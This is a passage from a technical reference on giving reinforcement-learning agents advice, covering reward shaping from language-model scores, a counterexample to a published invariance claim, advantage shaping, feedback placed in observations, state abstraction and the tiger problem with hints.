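Bad advice can still do damage. If a teacher is consistently wrong about an action, ten labels are enough to set the odds at about a million to one in favor of the wrong judgment. Whether the agent's own experience can outweigh those odds depends on how quickly the agent becomes certain. Bahrpeyma classes policy shaping as a method with empirical support but no formal guarantee. The language-based version in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* handles the problem as PIES does. It lowered the weight on the advice in steps over roughly the first 6,000 episodes of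 a video game, and for the last 4,500 the agent acted only on what it had learned from the reward.

### Potentials from a language model

A language model can score states, which people find hard to do. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, asks a model which of two states is closer to the goal, fits scores to many such answers, and rewards the agent for differences in score. The fitted scores of two states differ by the logarithm of the odds that the model prefers one to the other. If the model prefers one state in 80% of its answers, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. If its answers split evenly, the difference and the reward are both zero. Random guesses therefore cancel out, but a mistake the model makes every time still affects the reward.

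*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, by Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (August 2026), goes further by making the potential depend on a plan. A language model splits the task into subgoals, such as "pick up the key", and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal g. The potential Φ(s, g) is this rating times a constant c. The agent sees the current subgoal along with the state. A separate check decides when the agent has completed a subgoal and moves on to the next. The language model revises the plan at regular intervals or when the agent has spent too long on one subgoal.

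After each move, the agent receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

Hounwanou and colleagues state that for any bounded Φ, every optimal policy of the shaped task gives an optimal policy of the original one. They allow any rule for choosing subgoals that depends only on the state and the subgoal. In their proof, they apply the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell to pairs (s, g) and add that the choice of subgoals "does not affect the potential-invariance argument". If this were right, a designer could use an unreliable model both to plan and to score, and at worst the agent would learn slowly.

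The result held in a check on the three-state task. Going forward in both states remained the best policy under four different potentials, one of them 10 to 20 times the size of the task reward. But all four potentials depend only on the state, so the check does not cover a change of subgoal.

It also leaves out the terminal condition. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report that finishing is worth 0.71. This is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, and the 0.81 is the discounted potential of the final state, which should have been zero. The optimum survived in these four cases, but it would not have survived the potential of −2 at s2 from the earlier example. (The model's own scores can't be negative, though the proposition covers any bounded function.)

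### When the subgoal changes

The proposition fails when the subgoal changes. The following counterexample is this reference's own derivation and does not come from the paper.

Both scores in F use the old subgoal g. Suppose the agent completes "reach s1" by arriving in s1. The arrival score uses "reach s1", but the departure score uses the next subgoal, "reach s2", so the two differ and don't cancel. Each time the subgoal changes from g to g′ in a state s, the sum keeps a remainder of Φ(s, g) − Φ(s, g′), discounted to the start of the run.

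In the three-state task, let the plan be "reach s1", then "reach s2". The score for "reach s1" is 1 when the agent is in s1, and every other score is 0, including those in the final state. The constant c is 1, and the model renews the plan every two steps.

The agent starts in s0 and goes forward. It receives 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 in extra reward, and its subgoal becomes "reach s2". If it goes forward again, it receives the task reward of 1 and nothing extra. Finishing is therefore worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8.

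If the agent turns back instead, it receives −0.1 and no extra reward, since both scores for "reach s2" are 0. Two steps have passed, the agent is in s0, and the renewed plan again begins with "reach s1", so the agent can earn the 0.9 again. Looping is the best policy, and its value satisfies V = 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.1 + 0.9V), which gives V = 0.81 / 0.19, or about 4.26.

Adding up the remainders confirms this. A looping agent keeps a remainder of 1 at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, which comes to 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.74 after discounting. Looping earns −0.47 from the task itself, so the total is about 4.26, using unrounded values. The extra reward is a bonus of 0.9 for reaching s1 with no penalty for leaving, which causes the same problem as the bicycle reward. Any c above about 0.36 is enough to cause it.

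The example doesn't depend on renewing the plan every two steps. That rule needs a clock, which is not part of (s, g), so one could object that the proposition doesn't cover it. Every number above stays the same if the subgoal instead becomes "reach s1" whenever the agent returns to s0 and "reach s2" whenever it arrives in s1, and this choice depends only on where the agent is. The example also doesn't need a mistaken language model. The plan is correct, and a score of 0 for "reach s2" at s1 is harsh but not absurd.

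The repair is to use the new subgoal g′ on arrival:

F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g).

Each arrival score is now the next departure score, so the sum reduces to the score of the first state and subgoal, which the agent's actions can't affect.

| Extra reward | Finishing | Looping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | −0.47 |
| Old subgoal on arrival | 1.80 | 4.26 |
| New subgoal on arrival | 0.90 | −0.47 |

In the published algorithm, the line that computes the reward comes before the lines that advance or revise the plan, so the repair moves it below them. Hounwanou and colleagues estimate that shaping takes two calls to the language model per step, but the repaired term needs only one, because the program can store each arrival score and reuse it on departure.

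In this example, the repaired shaping reward no longer encourages progress. It is zero at every step because the subgoal changes as soon as the agent completes it, so the score of 1 never enters the sum. To encourage progress, the potential has to give credit for completed subgoals. If Φ is 1 in s1 under "reach s2", the agent again receives 0.9 for reaching s1. It then loses 1 when it leaves s1 in either direction, and finishing is still worth 0.9.

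The size of the error in the unrepaired version depends on the planner, because every completed subgoal can earn a bonus. Hounwanou and colleagues tested the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 as their planner on 20 tasks in small simulated rooms, for which they had written correct plans. It always produced a plan that their program could read, and on average it covered 54.8% of the correct subgoals in order. Its plans had 8 subgoals, compared with about 3.6 in the correct plans, and about 5 of the 8 matched nothing in the correct plan. Many were small movements, such as "Turn left to face the wall". If the bonus were calculated using the old subgoal on arrival, a planner like this would create bonuses in many irrelevant places.

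Their training run could not have revealed the problem because it used no shaping. Scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware, so they set c to zero and kept only the subgoals. The subgoals never advanced, because the program that checked for completion looked for phrases like "pick up", which the model didn't use. The agent succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, against 28.1% for one without a language model. Each agent had only three runs and about a sixteenth of the usual training, so little can be concluded from the difference.

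### What a potential may depend on

With the repair, Φ(s, g) is a fixed function of a larger state that includes the subgoal. Bahrpeyma likewise counts earlier potentials that follow the steps of a plan as ordinary fixed shaping. He divides potentials that do change into five cases, according to what they depend on. The examples below apply these cases to the kinds of advice discussed here.

| The potential depends on | Example | What the guarantee covers |
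|---|---|---|
| A schedule set in advance | A weight that fades by a fixed amount per step | The original task, with a clock added to the state |
| A summary that evolves by its own Markov rule | A subgoal that the planner picks from the current state and subgoal | The task with that summary added to the state |
| The learner's own values, data or policy | A potential that the agent learns while it trains, as in DPBA | Only a larger problem that includes the learner |
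| The whole history, with no adequate summary | A language model that scores the full transcript so far | Policies over histories |
| Information from after the move | A stored arrival score that a newer model has replaced, with the departure score left as it was | Nothing |

Implementation details can determine which row applies. Bahrpeyma discusses a 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko that learns a potential from a vision-language model's preferences, retrains it from time to time, and rescores stored moves. Müller and Kudenko argue that Devlin and Kudenko's result covers their method, but that result doesn't cover refreshing only the arrival scores or refreshing both scores of each stored move. Bahrpeyma couldn't tell from the description which of these the method does, and leaves its guarantee unconfirmed.

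### Critiques added to the advantage

Two methods from 2026 add the advice to the advantage instead of using potentials. One argument for doing so is that human feedback can resemble an advantage more than a reward. In experiments that Bahrpeyma cites, human trainers judged an action against what the learner could currently do, so they praised a clumsy attempt early in training but not later.

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* presents AREW, a method for training language models that must ask questions to solve a task, such as diagnosing a simulated patient. Each question gets a positive mark if it brings out new facts and a negative mark if it is useless. This mark is the u in the update's A + λu. In a run with three good questions and one useless one, each good question gets u = 1/3 and the useless one gets u = −1, so the marks sum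 to zero.

AREW beat ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons. In one task, where the model must infer a user's preferences, the average score rose from 18.3 to 80.3. The researchers then reversed each mark at random with a given probability. The score was 40.0 with 10% reversed, 65.0 with 20%, and 30.3 with 50%, at which point the marks carry no information. The score was higher with 20% reversed than with 10%, and still beat ordinary training with 50%, which suggests that chance differences between runs are large. The method probably tolerates some noise, but it is unclear from these figures how much.

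*Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) compares the agent's moves with a store of successful runs and plans from a language model. A close match gives a high utility U, and training uses A + ξU, where A is the advantage estimate and ξ is between 0 and 1. They argue that the training algorithm's convergence guarantees still hold because the method doesn't change the reward, and that U "naturally becomes negligible" as the advantage estimates improve.

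Leaving the reward unchanged does not guarantee that training finds the optimal policy, as we saw with the mistaken critic who added 0.4 to the advantage of turning back at s1. Where training ends up depends on whether the critic ever stops. Suppose he never does, and that the learner's advantages are otherwise exact. Training then favours turning back as long as the true loss from doing so is less than 0.4. That loss is 0.29 for an agent that otherwise always goes forward, and it grows as the agent turns back more often, because the agent may turn back again when it returns to s1. The loss reaches 0.4 when the agent turns back about 34% of the time, and training settles there, with a return of 0.78 from s0 instead of 0.90.

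A critic who added less than 0.29 would do no lasting harm here, and one who added more than 1.53 would make the agent turn back every time. A designer seldom knows these thresholds in advance. AREW makes the marks sum to zero over a run, but this doesn't prevent the harm, because the choice at s1 depends on the difference between the marks for its two actions. An addition has no effect on average only if it is the same for every action in a state.

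There is also no obvious reason for U to fade. It measures how closely the agent follows the stored runs, so it should grow as the agent learns to follow them. Meanwhile, as the policy settles, the advantage of the actions it usually takes shrinks towards zero, which gives U more relative weight late in training. This is harmless if the stored runs are optimal, but if one of them reached the goal by a detour, the agent keeps getting credit for taking that detour.

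Nourzad and Joe-Wong's results show no such harm. On a simple grid, their agent learned faster than the others and reached the same final return. On a harder task with a key and a locked door, it succeeded in 95.3% of new rooms, about the same as a method that consults a language model throughout training. But the guidance in these tests was mostly good, and DPBA's flaw appeared when the adviser on the four-square grid was bad. Lowering ξ to zero on a schedule, as PIES does, and then continuing to train would remove the bias whatever the quality of the guidance.

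## When adding feedback to the observation leaves the optimum unchanged

Advice added to the advantage affects the policy whether or not the advice is good, but an agent can learn to ignore advice in its observation. In a fully observed task, feedback that a critic adds only to the observation can be wrong every time without making a worse policy optimal, provided that three conditions hold.

Wang, Warnell and Stone (2022) proved a version of this result in *D-Shape*. Their agent learns to cross a grid with the help of a single demonstration. At each step, it sees its own square and the square that the demonstrator reached next, which serves as a hint about where to go. The demonstration may be poor, so following the hint may be a mistake.

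### The theorem and its proof

Let s be the state and f the feedback, which can be a word, a number or a long text. The agent sees the pair (s, f). Suppose that

1. the reward does not depend on f,
2. given the state and the action, the next state does not depend on f, and
3. the agent still sees s.

Then, for every f, the optimal value of (s, f) equals the optimal value of s in the original task. An optimal policy from the original task, which ignores f, is still optimal. A new optimal policy may depend on f, but in every situation it can reach, it takes only actions that were optimal in the original task.

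The proof uses value iteration, a procedure that computes optimal values by looking one step further ahead in each round. It starts with a table V that contains only zeros. In the original task, each round replaces V with a new table W:

W(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. If γ is below 1 and the rewards stay within fixed limits, the tables converge to the optimal values.

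With feedback, the table has an entry for every pair, and the rule becomes

W(s, f) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ Σ P(f′ | s, f, a, s′) × V(s′, f′)],

where the inner sum runs over the possible next pieces of feedback f′. The reward R and the probability P(s′ | s, a) don't contain f, by conditions 1 and 2. The agent can choose its best action separately for each s, by condition 3.

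Both tables start at zero, so at first V(s, f) = V(s) for every f. Suppose this still holds after some number of rounds. Then V(s′, f′) = V(s′) for every f′, so the inner sum is V(s′) times the total probability of all possible f′, which is 1. The two rules therefore give the same result, and W(s, f) = W(s). So the tables agree in every round, and their limits agree too.

The same argument applies to each action before we take the maximum over actions, so each action has the same optimal Q-value at (s, f) as at s. The best actions at (s, f) are therefore exactly the best actions at s, which proves the rest of the theorem.

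The result applies only to situations that the policy can reach. If the hint at s1 is always "forward", the pair (s1, "stay") never occurs, and an optimal policy may do anything there without losing reward. Wang and colleagues make the same exception, but otherwise show that an optimal policy will still act optimally in the original task whatever feedback a designer gives it, even if the feedback differs for each state.

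Their version also assumes that, given the current state, feedback and action, the next piece of feedback is independent of the next state. This would rule out a critic who comments on the state the agent just reached. The proof above doesn't need this assumption, because the probabilities of f′ add up to 1 for each s′ separately. The planner in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* may therefore choose a new subgoal after looking at the new state without changing the optimal policy, as long as the subgoal stays out of the reward.

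Condition 2 often holds automatically. Because the task is Markov, feedback based only on the past adds no information about what comes next beyond the current state. This is true even if the feedback is a transcript of the whole run so far.

### A hint that is always wrong

Suppose the hint in the three-state task always reads "stay". Going forward is still the best action in both states, so the optimal policy disobeys the hint at every step. An agent that obeys the hint never leaves s0 and gets −1, so obedience can be harmful even though the theorem holds. But obedience also lowers the reward the agent learns from, so training can correct it.

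The agent may also influence the feedback. Suppose a critic writes "well done" whenever the agent arrives in s1. An agent that circles between s0 and s1 keeps receiving praise, but the praise adds nothing to its return, unlike the bonus for forward moves.

Feedback can still decide between actions that are equally good. Suppose an agent can move forward by a left-hand or a right-hand path, with the same rewards and results. A policy that takes the path the hint names is optimal, and so is one that always takes the other path. Under the first policy, whoever writes the hints controls the agent's route. This matters if the designer cares about the route but forgot to include it in the reward.

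In a fully observed task, advice helps only during learning, while the agent doesn't yet know the best action. If each hint reduced the agent's reward by 0.01, the optimal policy would therefore be never to request one, however good the hints were.

### Merging states that differ only in their feedback

The theorem is a special case of older results about shrinking a task. Merging all pairs (s, f) that have the same s gives back the original task. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm that merges states in this way to produce a smaller MDP, which can be used to solve the larger one.

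Ravindran and Barto later studied a more general kind of merger, the MDP homomorphism. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) restates the definition, in which a homomorphism maps the states and actions of a large task onto those of a smaller one. Each action must have the same reward in both tasks, and the probability of entering a merged state must equal the total probability of entering the states it combines. Ravindran and Barto proved that optimal values then agree, and that an optimal policy of the small task is also optimal in the large one. Mapping (s, f) to s and leaving the actions unchanged meets both requirements under conditions 1 and 2.

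A homomorphism may also relabel actions. Suppose f is a light, and the agent's two buttons swap their effects whenever the light is on. Condition 2 fails because a button's effect depends on f. Turning the light on only renames the buttons, so the optimal value of each state is unchanged, but the agent now has to watch the light. If no relabelling is allowed, the relation between the merged states is a bisimulation, which Givan, Dean and Greig extended to MDPs in 2003. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group of bisimilar states. The pairs (s0, "stay") and (s0, "forward") are bisimilar under the theorem's conditions.

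These results also cover policies that are not optimal. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) reports that every policy of the small task keeps its value when carried over to the large one. Policies that ignore the feedback therefore keep their values and their ranking. The large task also adds policies that read the feedback, but none of them can have a higher value than the old optimum. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends the result for optimal policies to processes in which the agent's situation is its entire history, as when the feedback is a growing transcript.

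A weaker condition, that feedback never changes which action is best, does not guarantee that the agent can do without it. Walsh, Li and Littman show this in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, where they summarise their earlier classification of five ways to merge states. The strictest merges states only if their rewards and transitions match, as in a bisimulation, and planning and Q-learning then both find a policy that is optimal in the full task. The loosest merges states whenever they share an optimal action, and both methods can then settle on a worse policy.

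In one example, an agent can go left for no reward or right for a reward of 0.2, and both ways lead to a door. A sign on the door is green if the agent went left and red if it went right. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 if the sign is green and 0 if it is red, while walking away always gives −0.1. Opening the door is best under both signs, so the agent doesn't need the sign to decide what to do there. But an agent that can't see the sign has only one estimate, v, for the value of being at the door. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values going left at 0.9v and going right at 0.2 + 0.9v, so it goes right and gets 0.2 instead of 0.9. The theorem does not apply here because the reward depends on the sign.

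### A reward for obeying the hint

Condition 1 fails whenever the designer rewards the agent for following advice. Suppose the hint always reads "stay", and the agent receives a bonus b whenever its action matches the hint. An agent that never leaves s0 now receives b − 0.1 at each step, or 10 × (b − 0.1) in total, which exceeds 0.9 when b is above 0.19. At b = 0.25, staying forever returns 1.5, but it still returns −1 on the task reward alone.

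When the hint was correct ("forward"), the limit was a little above 0.4. A designer who wants to encourage obedience therefore faces a lower limit when the advice is bad, and usually can't tell in advance whether it is. The reward can also depend on f less obviously, for example when the program that assigns the reward reads the same text as the agent.

A reward can depend on the feedback without changing the optimal policy if the extra term is potential-based. D-Shape combines this kind of reward with feedback in the observation. It shows the agent the demonstrator's square g and adds a shaping term to the reward, using a potential Φ(s, g) equal to minus the distance between s and g. The potential on arrival is computed with the new g, which is the fix that the subgoal method in the previous section needed. Wang and colleagues used the same fix four years earlier. Their proof first shows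 that letting the agent see g leaves the optimal actions unchanged, then applies the shaping theorem to the larger task whose states are pairs (s, g). They also set the potential to zero at the end of each run.

In experiments, D-Shape learned more slowly from demonstrations that led to the wrong square, but it always reached the optimal return. With a good demonstration, it learned faster than a version that only added the demonstrator's square to the observation.

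### Feedback that predicts the next state

For condition 2, consider a bet on a fair coin. The agent calls heads or tails, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, so each call has an expected value of 0. If a hint gives the result in advance, an agent that follows it always wins. The optimal value rises from 0 to 1, and a policy that ignores the hint is no longer optimal.

The hint doesn't have to be reliable. If it is right with probability p, following it is worth 2p − 1, which is 0.2 when p is 60%. A hint that is always wrong is worth as much as a perfect one, because the agent can call the opposite. None of this damages the agent, but it changes the problem. The best policy now depends on a source that may not be there later. (If someone has already tossed the coin and covered it, the result is a hidden part of the present state, which raises the separate question of what feedback can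 reveal.)

Condition 2 also fails when the feedback acts on the world. A warning on a screen that other drivers can see may make them slow down. The same steering then has different results depending on the warning, even if the warning contains no new information for the agent.

Training data can violate the condition even when the live system satisfies it. D-Shape stores past moves and trains on them again with a different g, chosen from the squares that the agent visited in the same run. The agent visited some of these squares after the move, so they can contain information about how the move turned out.

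Relabeling stored bets by their outcome could teach an agent to take a bad bet. Suppose the coin bet has a loss of 1.2 instead of 1, so that taking it is worth −0.1 and declining is better. If we relabel the bets the agent won with the goal "won", every stored bet with that goal succeeds, so the agent learns to value the bet at 1 whenever its goal is "won". But the goal doesn't affect the coin, so an agent given that goal in use will take a bet it should decline.

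Wang and colleagues acknowledge the requirement and argue that their sampling approximately meets it. The problem can't arise if each move has only one possible result, because the state and action already determine what comes next. They also tested D-Shape on a grid where 10% of moves were random and found similar results, though the learning curves varied more.

### Feedback that hides the state

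Condition 3 fails when the hint replaces information the agent needs. Suppose that at each step the agent is randomly placed in state A or state B with equal probability. Pressing the first button in A or the second button in B gives a reward of 1, and any other choice gives 0. An agent that sees the state can earn 1 per step, or 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. If the words "press the first button" always overwrite the state, no policy can earn more than 0.5 per step on average, or 5 in total.

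Even good hints don't fully make up for losing the state. Jain and Grossmann checked 30 of their language model's hints by hand and found that 73% named the optimal action. If a hint that accurate replaced the state, the agent could earn 0.73 per step, which is less than it could earn from the state with no hint. Adding the same hint to the state would do no harm. They avoid the problem by putting the hint in its own field.

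In the three-state task, overwriting the state would not lower the best attainable return, because going forward is optimal in both s0 and s1. The three conditions are sufficient for the guarantee, but a particular task may not need all of them.

Research on attacks studies the worst case. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a state-adversarial MDP, in which an adversary shows the agent another state from a permitted set instead of the true state s. The adversary doesn't change the true state, the rewards or the transition probabilities.

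Their example has three states and two actions. In the first state, the second action gives a reward of 1 and the first gives 0. In the other two states, the rewards are reversed. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that always picks the right action has a value of 100. An adversary can make this policy choose wrongly every time, reducing its value to 0, by showing the agent the second state when it is in the first and the first state when it is in either of the others. A policy that picks at random has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, because its choices don't depend on the observation.

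A policy that always takes the first action does even better than random from two of the states, where it is worth 100, but it gets nothing from the third. Zhang and colleagues use this example to prove that a state-adversarial MDP may have no policy that is best from every state, which an ordinary MDP always has. An adversary that could change only f, not s, could not cause this problem, because the original optimal policy would ignore f and keep its full value.

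They also prove that the loss is at most a constant times the largest change that the adversary can cause in the policy's action probabilities. Their training method therefore penalises policies that react strongly to small changes in the observation. Applied to feedback, such a penalty would also limit how much the policy could benefit from good advice, because the policy would react less to it.

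Attackers can also alter rewards during training, which teaches the agent the wrong policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes these attacks from attacks on observations, which mislead an agent that is already trained. It also notes that the state-adversarial model covers ordinary sensor noise, so condition 3 can fail without an attacker.

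For a language model, the most likely cause of lost information is a full context window. Suppose the window holds 8,000 tokens (word fragments), and the file the agent is repairing takes up 7,000. A reviewer's comment of 2,000 tokens leaves no room for the last 1,000 tokens of the file. If the bug is in that part, the best attainable policy is now worse, even if the review is accurate. Some systems summarise earlier text to make room, as the context rule in Agent-R1 may do, and a summary can lose the same information less visibly. A designer can test for this by checking that everything in the context built without feedback is also in the context built with it.

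### When the conditions nearly hold

In practice, feedback may have a slight effect on the reward or carry a little information about the next state. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, study mergers of states that are only approximately alike. Lee and colleagues quote a bound by Ravindran and Barto on what such a merger can cost. The value lost by using the small task's optimal policy in the large task is at most

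2/(1 − γ) × [C1 + γξC2 / (2(1 − γ))],

where C1 is the largest difference in reward between the two tasks, C2 is the largest total difference in the probabilities of next states, and ξ is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards in the small task.

The bound is very loose. In the three-state task, it equals 20 × C1 + 99 × C2. A bonus of 0.05 for obeying the hint "stay" gives C1 = 0.05, so the bound allows a loss of 1. The true loss is zero, because the optimal policy doesn't change until the bonus exceeds 0.19. If feedback moves half a percentage point of probability from one next state to another, C2 is 0.01 and the bound allows a loss of 0.99, which is more than the whole task is worth. The bound does show that the loss from small violations is limited, but a designer would learn more from testing the policy.

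### How this compares with potential-based shaping

Both guarantees hold however bad the advice is, but they rest on different assumptions.

| | Potential-based term in the reward | Feedback in the observation |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must get right | The form of the term, the timing of the scores, and zero potential at the end of a run | Keeping f out of the reward and s in view |
| What must be true of the world | Nothing about the transitions | Given s and the action, f has no bearing on the next state |
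| Value of the old policies | All shift by the same amount from a given start | Unchanged, if they ignore f |
| New policies | None, if the potential depends only on the state | Policies that respond to f, none better than the old optimum |

A programmer can enforce the shaping theorem's conditions in code, but Condition 2 depends partly on the feedback source, and inspecting the training program won't show whether a critic has seen the coin. However, feedback in the observation doesn't require keeping track of potentials. The critic can change her mind between steps, and a run can end at any point without a leftover potential term.

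The shaping guarantee also holds when the agent can't see the whole state. The extra rewards cancel along every run, so they change the expected return of every available policy by the same amount. The theorem about observations doesn't cover this case, because the new text may give the agent information it was missing.

A designer can use the same feedback in both the observation and the reward, as D-Shape does. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends shaping to potentials that depend on arbitrary variables, including the history of the run. Its guarantee also requires that the agent's choice at any step cannot change the expected discounted potential left at the end of the run, for the reason Grześ identified.

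Neither method corrects a wrong task reward. If Hao's robot-arm task were fully observed, adding "keep 8 centimetres away from the pillars" to the observation would not change the optimal path, which passes closer than that.

Both guarantees also don't cover how learning proceeds. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) notes that shaped learners converge to the same optimal policies as unshaped ones but behave differently on the way. Feedback in the observation also gives the agent more to learn, because it multiplies the number of situations. The three-state task has four Q-values to learn, for two actions in each of two states. With ten possible messages it has forty, and a learner with a table must discover separately for each message that the message is irrelevant. If the critic writes free text and never repeats herself, such a learner never sees the same pair of state and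 message twice and can't learn at all. Neural networks can generalise from one message to another, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

Lee and colleagues deal with the same growth in tasks where the agent sees each state only after a delay, and so must also remember the actions it has taken since that state. With four actions and a delay of five steps, there are 1,024 possible action sequences for every state. If the environment is deterministic, many of these sequences lead to the same present state, and merging them leaves no more than the original number of states. To merge messages in the same way, a learner would have to know in advance that the messages don't matter.

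Jain and Grossmann's results may show this drawback. On their hardest task, agents with hints succeeded 20.4% of the time when the observation also included the mission text, compared with 29.5% without it. Extra text can't lower the best attainable return as long as everything else stays visible, because a policy can always ignore the text. The drop must therefore come from learning or from chance differences between runs. On the door-opening task, adding the mission text raised the success rate from 75.0% to 77.9%.

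## When feedback reveals what the agent could not see

Feedback in the observation can speed up learning whether or not the task is fully observed, but it can raise the best attainable return only when part of the state is hidden from the agent. For example, a critic who has looked behind a door can tell the agent something it could not learn from any amount of training. The task reward stays the same, but the old optimal policy is usually no longer optimal because a better one becomes available.

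### A tiger behind one of two doors

The tiger problem is a standard example of partial observability. A tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal probability, and a prize is behind the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the prize door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. In the version used here, the run ends when the agent opens a door, and later rewards count in full.

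Opening a door at random has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, so the agent should listen first. Hearing the tiger on the left multiplies the odds that it is there by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.67, and hearing it on the right divides them by the same number. The agent's decision therefore depends only on the lead, which is how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. The best plan is to listen until the lead is large enough and then open the opposite door.

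If the agent waits for a lead of three, the odds are 5.67³, or about 182 to 1, so it picks the right door with probability 99.45%. The final lead averages 3 × (0.9945 − 0.0055) = 2.97 towards the true side, and each listen adds an average of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 to it, so the agent listens about 4.24 times on average. The plan's expected reward is therefore 0.9945 × 10 − 0.0055 × 100 − 4.24 = 5.16.

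| Lead at which the agent opens a door | Chance of the right door | Average number of listens | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 1.00 | −7.50 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.68 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.24 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.70 | 4.19 |

If the first observation also includes a truthful message naming the tiger's door, the agent should open the other door immediately, for a return of 10. Listening for a lead of three is still worth 5.16, but it is no longer optimal.

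If the hint is right only 85% of the time, it is equivalent to one free listen. The agent starts with a lead of one, and the best plan is worth 6.16, exactly 1 more than without the hint. If the hint is right 95% of the time, obeying it immediately is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, which is less than the agent would get by ignoring it. The best plan is worth 7.38. The agent keeps listening, then follows the hint once the sounds favour it by one or overrules it once they go against it by five.

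| Accuracy of the hint | Obey it immediately | Ignore it and listen | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −45.00 | 5.16 | 5.16 |
| 85% | −6.50 | 5.16 | 6.16 |
| 95% | 4.50 | 5.16 | 7.38 |
| 99% | 8.90 | 5.16 | 8.90 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 5.16 | 10.00 |

Always following the hint beats ignoring it only when the hint is right more than about 95.6% of the time. An agent trained with truthful hints has no reason to listen, so if the hints become random without its knowledge, its expected return drops from 10 to −45 (first row), whereas random hints do no harm to an agent that knows they are random.

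### Why the best attainable return can't fall

The last column of the table is never below 5.16 because the agent can ignore the feedback and follow any policy it could have followed without it. Such a policy earns what it earned before, provided that the feedback doesn't change the reward, remove anything from the agent's old observations or directly affect the world. The best policy with feedback therefore earns at least as much as the best policy without it.

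Statisticians have a more general version of this argument. They call a source of information an experiment and describe it by the probability of each signal in each possible state. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture, gives an example with two states and three signals. The signals have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the first state, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the second. Replacing each occurrence of the second signal with the first or third, chosen by a fair coin flip, produces a cruder experiment. It has two signals, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 in the first state and 0.25 and 0.75 in the second.

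The cruder experiment is called a garbling of the original, and nobody can reverse the garbling. From even odds, the original experiment's first signal raises the probability of the first state to 0.6 / 0.7, or 86%, while the cruder experiment's first signal raises it only to 75%. More coin flips can only bring the 75% closer to 50%.

Blackwell's theorem states that one experiment is at least as useful as another in every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. Deleting the feedback from an observation is a garbling, so the observation with feedback is at least as useful as the one without. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended the theorem to experiments with infinitely many outcomes. The original theorem concerns a single decision, but *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (de Oliveira, 2018) gives a proof that extends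 to information arriving over time.

The "only if" half of the theorem matters when a designer has to choose between two critics. Suppose the agent can't listen but may walk away from the doors for a return of 0. Critic A always names the left door when the tiger is there, and names each door half the time when the tiger is on the right, so she is right 75% of the time overall. Critic B is right 85% of the time wherever the tiger is.

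Critic B's advice is worth nothing here, because opening a door based on it has an expected return of −6.5 and the agent does better to walk away. Critic A names the right-hand door in a quarter of runs, and the tiger is then certainly behind it. The agent can open the other door and collect 10, so her advice is worth 2.5. If the agent instead won 1 for guessing the tiger's side correctly and lost 1 for guessing wrong, critic B would be the better adviser, with an expected return of 0.7 against critic A's 0.5. Neither critic's advice is a garbling of the other's, so which is better depends on the task.

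*New Sufficient Conditions for Lower Bounding the Optimal Policy of a POMDP* (2018) describes two sensors that Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank. One is more accurate for states in the middle of a range, and the other for states at its ends. The paper uses another ordering, Lehmann precision, to compare the optimal rewards of two tasks that differ only in how accurately the agent observes the state.

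The difference between the best returns with and without a hint is also the most reward an agent should give up for the hint. In the original tiger problem, this is 10 − 5.16 = 4.84 for a truthful hint and exactly 1, the penalty for listening once, for a hint that is right 85% of the time. The difference is zero in a fully observed task. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) studies this trade-off for a sensor with two modes, where the high-resolution mode gives more accurate observations but carries a larger penalty.

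Advice in the reward can also reveal hidden information if the agent's policy can use past rewards. Suppose a designer gives the tiger problem a discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of 10 when the tiger is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the shaping reward for listening is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 if the tiger is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. After listening once, the agent can work out where the tiger is from its reward. The shaping theorem still holds for every policy that uses only the original observations, but policies that use the reward can now do better.

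### Hints for agents in small rooms

The agents in Jain and Grossmann's experiments see only part of their surroundings. The three tasks come from BabyAI, a set of simulated rooms with goals stated in words. In GoToObj, the agent walks to the only object in a room. In OpenDoor, it reaches a door specified by colour or location. In PickupLoc, it picks up an object described by its location.

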